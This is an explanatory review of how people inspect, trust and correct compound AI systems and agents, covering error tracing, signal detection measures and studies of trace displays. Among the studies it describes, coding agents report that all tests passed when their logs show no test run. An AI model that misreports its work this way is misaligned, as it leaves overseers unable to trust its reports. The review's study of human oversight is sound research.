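# Evaluating compound AI systems by how well people inspect, trust and correct them

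## What compound AI systems are and why accuracy does not show how well people can oversee them

A compound AI system does a task by combining several components, such as language models, search engines, databases, other software tools or AI agents. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group, which had observed that better performance increasingly came from such combinations rather than from single models. Researchers use the term loosely, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses it to cover what others call multi-agent systems, language model pipelines or language model programs. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines it more strictly, requiring explicit control logic that determines which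 component handles an input, what context that component receives and how the intermediate results are combined. In an agent, a language model does much of this work itself by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools. The trace is the record of those steps and the accompanying messages, sources and screenshots.

Developers usually score such systems by accuracy, the share of tasks on which the final answer matches a known correct answer. Users have no answer key, so they must judge from the output, and perhaps a trace, whether the work is good enough to use.

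### How an early error reaches a plausible answer

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on the model Qwen3.5-27B that was asked to find the oldest hospital in the United States and the electric vehicle charging stations near it. The agent had to identify the hospital before it could search for nearby stations. At step 6 it looked for the hospital through Wikipedia and got no result. At step 7 it relied on what the model had learned in training and named the wrong hospital. At step 8 it used that name to search for charging stations, and the search succeeded. The final answer was wrong, although it followed logically from the earlier steps.

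Someone who reads only that answer sees a hospital and a list of chargers, with no gap and no error message. The sign of a problem is earlier in the trace, where a failed lookup comes just before a name with no source. An automatic check on whether the charger search ran properly would pass the run, because the search itself worked. In another case from the same set, an agent had to find the user with the 24th most comments on a project. Its code counted comments by display name, which merged two people who shared one, and it returned the wrong user without an error.

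Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the error to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a run of 50 steps, that means an error at about step 9 and a visible failure about 33 steps later. In 72% of the failed runs, the trace held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

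Those percentages come from annotations by Claude, Anthropic's language model, with only one instance reading each trace. Most of the runs come from a public collection called Who&When, whose agents used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail. Still, if anything like this pattern holds for newer systems, the material a human checker needs is often in the trace, much earlier than where most people would look.

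### Inspection, trust, reliance and correction

Inspection is looking at an output or a trace to decide whether the work is right. For the hospital request, a reviewer would need to spot the failed lookup and the unsourced name. Researchers measure inspection by having people judge outputs that the researchers already know are right or wrong, often because they planted the errors (seeded errors). The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer marks as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong.

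Trust is an attitude towards the system, usually measured with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. However, intending to rely on a system is different from relying on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, students called AI weak at mathematics and expected it to make things up. They used it anyway because nobody would see their mistakes and it was always available: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that people can have low trust scores and still use a system heavily.

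Reliance is whether a person accepts, changes or rejects an output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found little agreement about how to measure it. Some studies count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer, regardless of whether the AI was right. Over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output, does take this into account. But it is still a flawed measure, because it includes people who had already reached the same wrong answer alone, even though the advice changed nothing.

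Two newer measures address this by comparing a person's answers before and after the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. Both measures need a first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. That design suits a doctor reading a scan much better than someone who asks an agent for a finished report or program. That person has no first answer because they used the agent to avoid doing the work themselves.

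Correction means changing a plan, a step or an output so that the final result is right, so the natural way to measure it is to check that result. It is a separate skill from inspection. A user who notices the wrong hospital and types in the right name has still not corrected the answer, because the charging stations are for the old location and the search must run again. Going back to an earlier point does not always help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs, and that in 56 the agent would have repeated the faulty plan or policy.

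### Two reviewers with the same score

Inspectors approve or reject output that may contain an error. Psychologists have long analysed such judgements with signal detection theory, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight of AI. The signal is an error in the output. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a good one is a false alarm.

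Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B rejects 15 of the wrong outputs and 15 of the 80 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (hits) | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong outputs approved (misses) | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Good outputs rejected (false alarms) | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Good outputs approved | 80 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
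| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 18.75% |

A and B give the same number of correct verdicts, but A approves every output, including all 20 that are wrong. B approves 70 outputs, of which 5 are wrong, so the error rate in the approved work falls from 20% to about 7%. B catches 15 errors that A misses but also rejects 15 good outputs, so B is the better reviewer whenever a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection.

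Signal detection theory splits B's performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), expresses how well a reviewer tells wrong work from good work. The theory treats each output as producing some amount of apparent "wrongness" in the reviewer's mind, higher on average for wrong outputs than for good ones, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and a d′ of zero means no ability to discriminate at all. The formula is

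d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. For B, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.1875) is about −0.89, which gives a d′ of about 1.56.

The other number is the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which marks the point at which the reviewer starts rejecting. B's criterion is about 0.11, which is close to neutral but leans slightly towards approval. A negative value would mean a leaning towards rejection. A reviewer can move this point without getting better at telling errors from good work. To catch 90% of the errors, a reviewer with B's sensitivity would also have to reject about 39% of the good work.

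d′ is undefined for Reviewer A, because z(0) is minus infinity. The standard fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the totals of wrong and good outputs. This gives A a d′ of about 0.52, which looks respectable even though A read nothing. The value is above zero only because there are fewer wrong outputs (20) than good ones (80). Studies that report d′ should therefore also report the raw counts, especially when some participants approve everything.

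The count of correct verdicts gets more misleading as systems improve. If only 2 outputs in 100 are wrong and B's two rates stay the same, A scores 98 and B about 81.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a theme was present, differed significantly between the groups. But the groups that received a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than the group working without AI. A group that could explore evidence but got no recommendation showed no significant shift. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed. The study measured how well people detected themes rather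 than AI mistakes, and the lack of a significant difference in accuracy does not establish the "same performance" of the title. It does show that an interface can change how much evidence people require without the change showing up in their accuracy scores.

False alarms can be a larger problem than missed errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models caught nearly every error. But in the model most prone to false alarms, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account of how the recommender had reached its choice grew more detailed. The rates for the two Claude models barely changed. The reviewers were not people, and the evidence of each error was always visible, so the result does not carry over to human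 review of a long trace. The study also recorded whether a reviewer who rejected a wrong output named the actual fault. This is worth copying, because someone who rejects the hospital answer over a spelling mistake would otherwise be credited with catching the real error.

### The case for testing people and systems together

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers test the wrong unit. Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a human working alone, and because benchmarks steer research, these push it towards replacing people. The paper also argues that technology that substitutes for labour can lower wages and widen inequality, but its point about measurement does not depend on this economic claim. Scores for an AI working alone mostly reward confident, definite answers. They give developers little reason to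 build systems that admit uncertainty, ask about unclear requests or explain themselves to someone looking for faults.

They propose instead to score the person and the AI as a team on the quality of their joint work, the effects on the person (learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance), and how smoothly the two work together, including how they recover from mistakes. The weights would depend on the job. Where an AI decides and a human supervises, they would give the most weight to the error detection rate and how well the supervisor sustains attention. The error detection rate is the same as the catch rate. A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on it, so the false alarm rate should be measured too.

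The paper proposes a first test in which humans alone, AI alone, and the two together would work on real software issues from open-source projects. When together, they would work either at the same time or in turns. Researchers would record how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions and how often those decisions are right. The paper contains no results from such a test.

Accuracy benchmarks are still useful. Anyone can cheaply run the same fixed questions on a new model within days of its release and compare the score with last year's. Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, and participants differ in skill and motivation, which makes results noisy and hard to reproduce. Adding a person can also make the final result worse than the AI's own. And an overseer needs to know the system's error rate, because the value of a review depends on it. Reviewer B raises one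 false alarm for every error caught when 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, but about twelve when only 2 are wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They want to keep solo benchmarks for basic screening, use simulated users to compare designs quickly, and save studies with real participants for systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated users probably understate human bias and fatigue. This is a serious limitation for evaluating oversight, because bias and fatigue are among the main reasons reviewers miss things.

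Final-answer accuracy is also an incomplete measure of the system itself. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,790 runs of research agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the runs that ended successfully, 36.9% contained errors along the way, such as treating an unsupported claim as settled, that a benchmark of final answers would not detect.

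Team scores can also mislead, because a joint result can be good even when the person contributed nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a framework for testing how well people work with AI, includes 155 simulated runs in which the "candidate" only copied the AI's work. Only one run met the passing standard, but another 85 were correct and safe. Scoring the joint product alone would have given the copier credit for those 85 runs. An evaluation of oversight therefore has to record what the person approved, rejected and changed, and whether each decision was right.

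### What an overseer needs

Even a careful record of verdicts does not show why a reviewer failed. A March 2026 framework helps with this question. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its workings, its output or the setting in which it is used creates a risk. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard is more demanding than a catch rate, because a reviewer might catch many trivial errors and miss the one that matters. Their work is partly a response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

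In their account, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available, that the overseer notice it, and that the overseer interpret it correctly. Each of these conditions can fail separately in the hospital case. The interface may show only the final answer. It may show the whole trace, but the user may miss the failed lookup among the other steps. Or the user may see the failed lookup and assume that the agent found the name somewhere else.

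Intervention requires capability and feasibility. Users are capable if they have the authority, skill and willingness to act and understand the situation correctly. Intervention is feasible if some action would deal with the problem without taking too much time or effort. A user who knows that the hospital is wrong but can only accept the answer or start the whole job again has poor means of intervening, however well they inspected the answer.

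Reviewer A's catch rate of 0% could result from a failure at any of these points. A may have had no trace to read, may have read one and missed the errors, or may have seen the errors and had no practical way to reject the work. These problems need different remedies, such as a better display, more authority or more time, and a manager cannot tell from the catch rate which one is needed.

The framework also separates oversight by timescale. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report is working in real time, while a developer who watches for declining performance over many cases and retrains the model is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer may also enforce legal or contractual duties at both levels. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed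 a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. These exercises tested whether the template was usable and identified problems, but they did not show that it reduces harm. The paper also notes that overseers can introduce errors of their own, and that real-time human oversight may not be feasible where many models or agents interact.

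## Finding errors in the record of a web agent's steps

Designers give agents a trace so that users can find a mistake like the wrong hospital before they act on the answer. Few people will read a record of every click, but a shorter trace may leave out the step that went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in traces of different designs. The team, nearly all from Microsoft Research, used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents, so they were probably better at finding errors than the average user.

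### The trace and the controls

When a user types a task into Magentic-UI, the system proposes a plan that the user can edit before anything runs. As the agent works, a text panel describes each action under the plan step it belongs to. Collapsing a step hides its actions and leaves a summary. A second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon beside each action opens the matching screenshot. When the run ends, the agent gives a final answer and summarizes how it reached it.

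The user can take over the browser at any point, send the agent a message, or leave it running and start another task. The agent must ask for approval before it does anything irreversible. Users also have plenty of information, and the studies mainly tested whether they could find errors in the record.

### The aquarium task

The first study looked at how people check the agent's work with the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, saving every tuna appetizer from a recipe website to a file, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The paper does not name the model used. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium answers wrong. In the failed pizza order,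 the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart held only two.

The family in the aquarium task had two adults and children aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits in a year. The answer was the price of four days of tickets minus the price of the passes. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it used an estimate. The estimate became one of several numbers in a calculation that looked fine, but every dollar of error in it changed the answer by four dollars. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three reached the right answer.

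Some of the agent's choices never appeared as actions, so a list of actions is a poor place to look for mistakes in them. The aquarium has separate prices for residents of Washington state, and visitors have to tick a box to claim them. The agent left the box unticked, in effect assuming that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent did not satisfy both requests. At the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption. The task did not mention residence in either case, so the assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the website.

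Ten of the twelve answers were wrong, even though the researchers accepted defaults such as non-resident prices unless the participant had asked for something else. This is the failure rate of the person and the agent together, not the share of errors that people missed. It includes the three people who spotted the estimate but could not get a correct figure.

Participants' criteria for a correct result also changed as they worked. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Others added items to the food order after seeing the menu, or asked for a new file format after seeing the first. When the restaurant's website caused problems, one participant switched to a table comparing several vendors. Another saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and called that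 "probably good enough".

This makes a catch rate hard to calculate, because it requires a fixed list of wrong outputs. The participant who accepted five recipes knew that one was missing, so it would be a mistake to count that as over-reliance. In this study, the researchers adjusted their marking to each person's changes. For the next two studies, they chose questions with a single right answer, which gave them results they could count but left out much of how people had used the agent.

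Several participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed off. A guessed ticket price does not look wrong, so it would not prompt them to check. One participant saw that the agent had left the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the result anyway. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents using o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and judged that only about 3 of every 12 steps held anything a person would need to verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loads, scrolling and failed attempts. Cutting all of these could remove useful evidence, since the best clue in the hospital case was a failed lookup.

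### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. They call these design probes, meaning rough designs for exploring an idea.

Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. If the agent repeated something, such as looking up reviews for six different hikes, a larger box surrounds the repeated part. Clicking a box opens screenshots with the relevant information highlighted.

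Citation is a short text that states the answer, justifies it and briefly describes the process. The reader can click underlined names and actions to see the supporting screenshots.

Specification concerns whether the answer meets the user's needs, regardless of the process. One part is a checklist of requirements that someone could write before the run starts, such as that a search for a Friday train fare covers Friday trains. The other part lists assumptions that affect the answer but are hard to foresee, such as that a family buying a museum membership will not bring guests. The residency problem at the aquarium would belong in this second part.

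This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, so the researchers made every display by hand from finished runs by an agent using GPT-4o. They followed the trace even where it was wrong, ticking a requirement if the trace reported that the agent had met it. Participants imagined they were returning to a finished task. They saw the question, the agent's answer, one of the three displays and the full original trace, and then judged whether the answer was correct by choosing "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm". For each design, two of the agent's answers were wrong and one was right. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

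| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong outputs | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Accuracy on right outputs | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Mean time on wrong outputs | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Mean time on right outputs | 320 seconds | 574 seconds | 492 seconds |

Specification had the best results, but the three designs used different tasks, and only six judgments separate the best from the worst. One of the wrong answers under Flowchart was a link to dog genome files. The question didn't name a database, and the agent's link came from a different database from the answer key's link. Citation and Specification each had a wrong answer stating that nothing met the user's criteria, which may make people more suspicious than a plausible link would.

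The marking also differed between designs. The researchers realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a fair response to some tasks, and the first author decided which ones before the analysis. That response counted as correct for both of Citation's wrong outputs but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. People using Specification also spent longer on the wrong outputs and opened the original trace eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation. They may have caught some of the errors because of that extra reading rather than because of the checklist.

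The reasons people gave are more informative than the ranking. Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to a sensible process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another said that the steps followed logically from the plan. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. One task asked for highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. Finding the hikes, checking their ratings and reading their reviews is a good plan, but the box for reading reviews looks the same whether or not the agent read them properly. The agent returned two hikes, only one of which was among the four in the answer key.

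Looking at the process helps when a step is missing. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. Many others used the process to justify accepting answers that were right. So the process is useful evidence about whether the agent had a suitable method, but people made mistakes when they took it as evidence that the agent had applied the method correctly.

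Highlighted evidence could similarly mislead. Four participants accepted a wrong answer partly because the display showed evidence for it, and some did not open every screenshot when a claim had several. Removing the process also caused difficulties. One participant complained that in Specification the "context is very torn apart", and another could not combine its separate items to reach a decision. But a third ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other two designs gave an impression of "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

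On average, participants liked the original Magentic-UI trace least of the four displays. But when the researchers also asked eight of them which display best supported checking, they ranked that trace first on average because of its detail.

### Requirements, assumptions and linked evidence

The third study compared a new display with the old one. The new display kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and a list of assumptions, each with a short explanation. A requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Icons linked each item to its evidence, which was highlighted in the trace, the screenshot or the code, and users could also open the website. The old display had the text, the screenshots and the final summary. The researchers added a magnifying tool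 to both displays.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from a GPT-5 agent, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and tasks, asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer, and let them use a browser freely. As before, the researchers made the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand.

Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) with the old display and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. We can use the paper's average times to work out how those judgments divide.

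| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs approved | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean time per judgment | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Mean time when rejecting a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when rejecting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Mean confidence when approving a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
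| Mean confidence when approving a right output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The catch rate was 54% with both displays. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two false alarms with the old display and none with the new one. Pooling the judgments and applying the log-linear correction gives a d′ of about 1.38 for the old display and 2.15 for the new, but this apparently large gain in sensitivity rests on those two judgments. A study would need far more participants to tell an improvement of this size from chance.

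The researchers reported effects as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For accuracy, g was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), and for time it was −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26). The paper bases its claim that people found errors faster on the cases where they correctly rejected a wrong output. These took about 41 seconds less with the new display (g = −0.65, −1.54 to 0.12). All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an effect in the other direction. The time saving is plausible, but this study does not establish it.

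Confidence also rose overall (g = 0.56), but the interval was very wide (−1.19 to 2.51). The rise was largest when people approved a wrong output, where it could do the most harm (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). Of the nine intervals in the paper's results, only this one excludes zero, and it barely does. It is based on 11 judgments with each display, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats judgments by the same person as independent.

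Even so, the pattern is worrying. With the old display, people were much less confident when they approved a wrong output than when they approved a right one (3.64 against 5.05), and that doubt gave them a reason to look again. With the new display, this difference disappeared (4.82 against 4.71). *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an agent's code, also measures confidence separately from whether those people dealt with a hidden defect.

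The green ticks may be part of the explanation. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement also got a green tick when the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. The user then saw an answer, a trace and a checklist that agreed, but all three came from the same source. One participant noticed that the display showed no degrees of confidence and seemed "100% confident" whenever there was a tick. Another approved an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

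Linked evidence also helps little when the mistake is an omission. For one question, the agent had to identify which members of Apple's board had not held top executive posts at their companies when they joined. It named only Susan Wagner, but the answer key also included Wanda Austin and Ronald Sugar. Evidence about Wagner can be sound without showing that two names are missing. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

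### Whether a list of steps supports checking

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that describing and summarising an agent's steps "does not adequately support effective human verification". This is fair as a description of how well people did. With the old display, experienced users approved 11 of 24 wrong outputs, even though they knew their job was to check the answer and had a browser and about five minutes. People with less time and no instruction to check would probably do worse.

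It is harder to say how much of this the list caused. None of the three studies had a group that saw only the final answer, so they cannot show how much the trace helped, if at all. Many participants in the third study used the browser to do the task themselves, and may have caught errors that way with either display. The new display also contained the full list of steps, so the comparison tests adding to the list rather than replacing it. In the aquarium task, part of the problem was that the agent could not find the price even after the user had noticed the guess.

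In a separate test with 14 participants, Zhang and colleagues compared their system, HANSEL, with an ordinary display of the agent's answer and its source links. HANSEL picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and opens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Both versions included the list of steps. Participants had to submit the right answer themselves, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one. When the agent was wrong, they succeeded 60.7% of the time with the ordinary display and 67.9% with HANSEL. Overall accuracy was 75.0% with the ordinary display and 82.1% with HANSEL, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the tasks they got right, participants took an average of 168 seconds with the ordinary display and 130 seconds with HANSEL. Their confidence over all tasks was 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the ordinary display and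 6.05 with HANSEL.

The last two differences were statistically significant. So two teams with different designs both found that people checked faster and felt surer, with no clear improvement in accuracy. Both samples were small enough to miss a useful gain, and accuracy tended to be higher with the new display in both studies. But confidence rose more clearly than accuracy in each case, which is a reason not to judge such tools by how well users think they have checked.

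Showing evidence without a verdict might help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. When the assistant's own judgment was correct, seeing only the evidence it had gathered, alongside search results, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its judgment was wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy, which was 64.0% compared with 61.5% without help. No other form of help achieved both results. Checking a fact is simpler than checking a long web task, but it may be worth trying Magentic-UI's linked evidence without the green ticks.

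The worry that summaries hide mistakes in execution has better support. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' closing reports with logs of their actions in more than 5,000 real sessions, most of them with Claude Code. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave things out, so the low figure alone doesn't show that the reports were bad. Unsupported claims were more serious. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Reports from sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code were only slightly less complete than the others, so an incomplete report is a weak sign of trouble.

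People who see no log are in a worse position. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether people could tell from an AI's written output alone if it had followed instructions about how to work, such as opening each file individually instead of processing them in one batch. Nine raters without special expertise judged 29 items from sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The AI had followed the instructions in 15 of the items, but the majority of raters did not recognise any of these. The raters also agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement).

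A rater who distrusted every session would also score zero out of 15 while catching every violation, so that score needs careful interpretation. Shin also offers a mathematical argument that no reader of the text could detect the difference, but it assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the AI's behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Language models that judged the same 29 items from the text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible verdicts. A program that read the logs of the AI's actions was right at least 95% of the time, but it had only two possible verdicts.

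## How developers locate and correct a failure inside a team of agents

A user checking an agent's answer mainly needs to know whether to accept it. A developer also has to locate the error that decided the outcome, get the failed run to a correct answer, and change the system so that later runs avoid the error. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. In the hospital case, supplying the right name and searching for chargers again would fix that run, but the agent could still guess after its next failed lookup.

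### Human judgments about an image-captioning pipeline

Researchers worked on this problem before agents were built on large language models. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) analysed a system that captioned photographs using three components in a fixed order. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, each with a confidence score. A language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture. A reranker then picked the caption that best matched the picture. Crowd workers judged the system's captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% satisfactory.

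The analysis method, Pandora, groups the images by content and trains decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no rules) to predict which captions people will reject. Workers accepted every caption in the vegetables group but only 58.6% in the kitchen group. Some trees used the content of the image and others the state of the components. One rule was that a caption was more likely to fail if the detector's confidence in its words was 0.92 or lower.

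Pandora could show that a component often made a particular mistake. For example, the detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, though only 3.8% contained one. But Pandora could not show how many bad captions that mistake caused, because its decision trees only find conditions that tend to accompany failure. Some trees were also weak predictors. A single tree based on the content that workers had listed was right for 59.7% of images, compared with 57.8% for predicting "satisfactory" every time. A single tree based on workers' corrections to the components reached 71.1%.

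To find out whether a component is responsible for a failure, someone has to change its output and rerun the rest of the system. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this with the same captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, and the 2018 analysis reused their data. Workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed captions that were badly written or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. Other workers then judged the new results.

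| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The experiment, in which the full set of fixes cost $1,850, showed that they were wrong. But the gain from fixing a component doesn't measure that component's share of the blame. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. A better output from any of the three might have prevented the error.

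A correct fix to one component can make the final result worse. In an image-captioning system, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the word "computer", the language model produced a caption about a person, because it rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely. Correcting only the words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%.

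### How VeriLA scores each agent

A team of agents is harder to analyse than this pipeline, because the order of work changes with the task and one agent may act many times. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) proposes a four-step method for directing people to the agents that have probably failed.

1. People write a registry of agents, which gives each one a role, an expected input and an expected output. They also write criteria for judging it. The criteria for a "subtract" agent are that the result is correct, that the format is right and that the agent had enough information.
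2. A planning agent breaks the task into subtasks and assigns them to agents from the registry. The plan is a graph whose arrows show which agents use the output of which others.
3. After the agents have run, a verifier estimates whether each one did its job. The verifier is a random forest, a standard statistical classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on human pass or fail labels. Its 26 inputs include a language model's marks on the human criteria, several measures of the agent's uncertainty, and the agent's position in the plan.
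4. A formula combines the verifier's scores into one score for the whole task, so that people can inspect the lowest-scoring tasks first.

The simplest formulas take the lowest score or the average. The others are weighted averages of the form

task score = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is the score of agent i and wᵢ is its weight. The weight can depend on how close the agent is to the start or end of the plan, or on how many arrows enter or leave it.

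The paper's example is a word problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One agent extracts the numbers, two subtract and one multiplies. The first subtraction gives 5 instead of 13, and the agents after it return nothing.

Suppose the verifier scores the four agents 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The lowest score is 0.2 and the average is about 0.43. If each score is weighted by the agent's number of outgoing arrows (3, 1, 1 and 0), the task scores 0.64, because the agent that extracted the numbers scored 0.9 and feeds all the others. This formula also gives no weight to the last agent, which produces the answer. The task would still score well if only the multiplication had failed.

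Sung and colleagues tested VeriLA on four sets of mathematical reasoning problems, using GPT-4o for every agent and removing invalid plans by hand beforehand. The verifiers predicted the human labels with an average accuracy of 88%. This is promising, but the paper does not report the catch rate and false alarm rate separately, so the verifiers could still have missed many failures, as Reviewer A did.

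The labels also make the test easier than real inspection. For the largest set, three crowd workers labelled each of 1,975 subtasks. They agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.41), so Sung and colleagues kept only the 973 subtasks on which all three agreed. This made the training data cleaner but removed the half that people found hardest to judge, where a developer would most want help.

At the level of whole tasks, no formula found failures fastest on all four sets. The average and the outgoing-arrow formula were the most stable, and the paper suggests them as defaults. The held-out tests for three of the sets had only 31 to 40 tasks each.

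The study did not measure whether VeriLA reduces the effort of inspecting failures, and the paper leaves a comparison with and without it to future work. People also had to write the registry and criteria in advance and provide nearly 6,000 labels for the largest set alone. Whether VeriLA saves effort would depend on how many later runs could reuse that work.

### Disagreement about the decisive error

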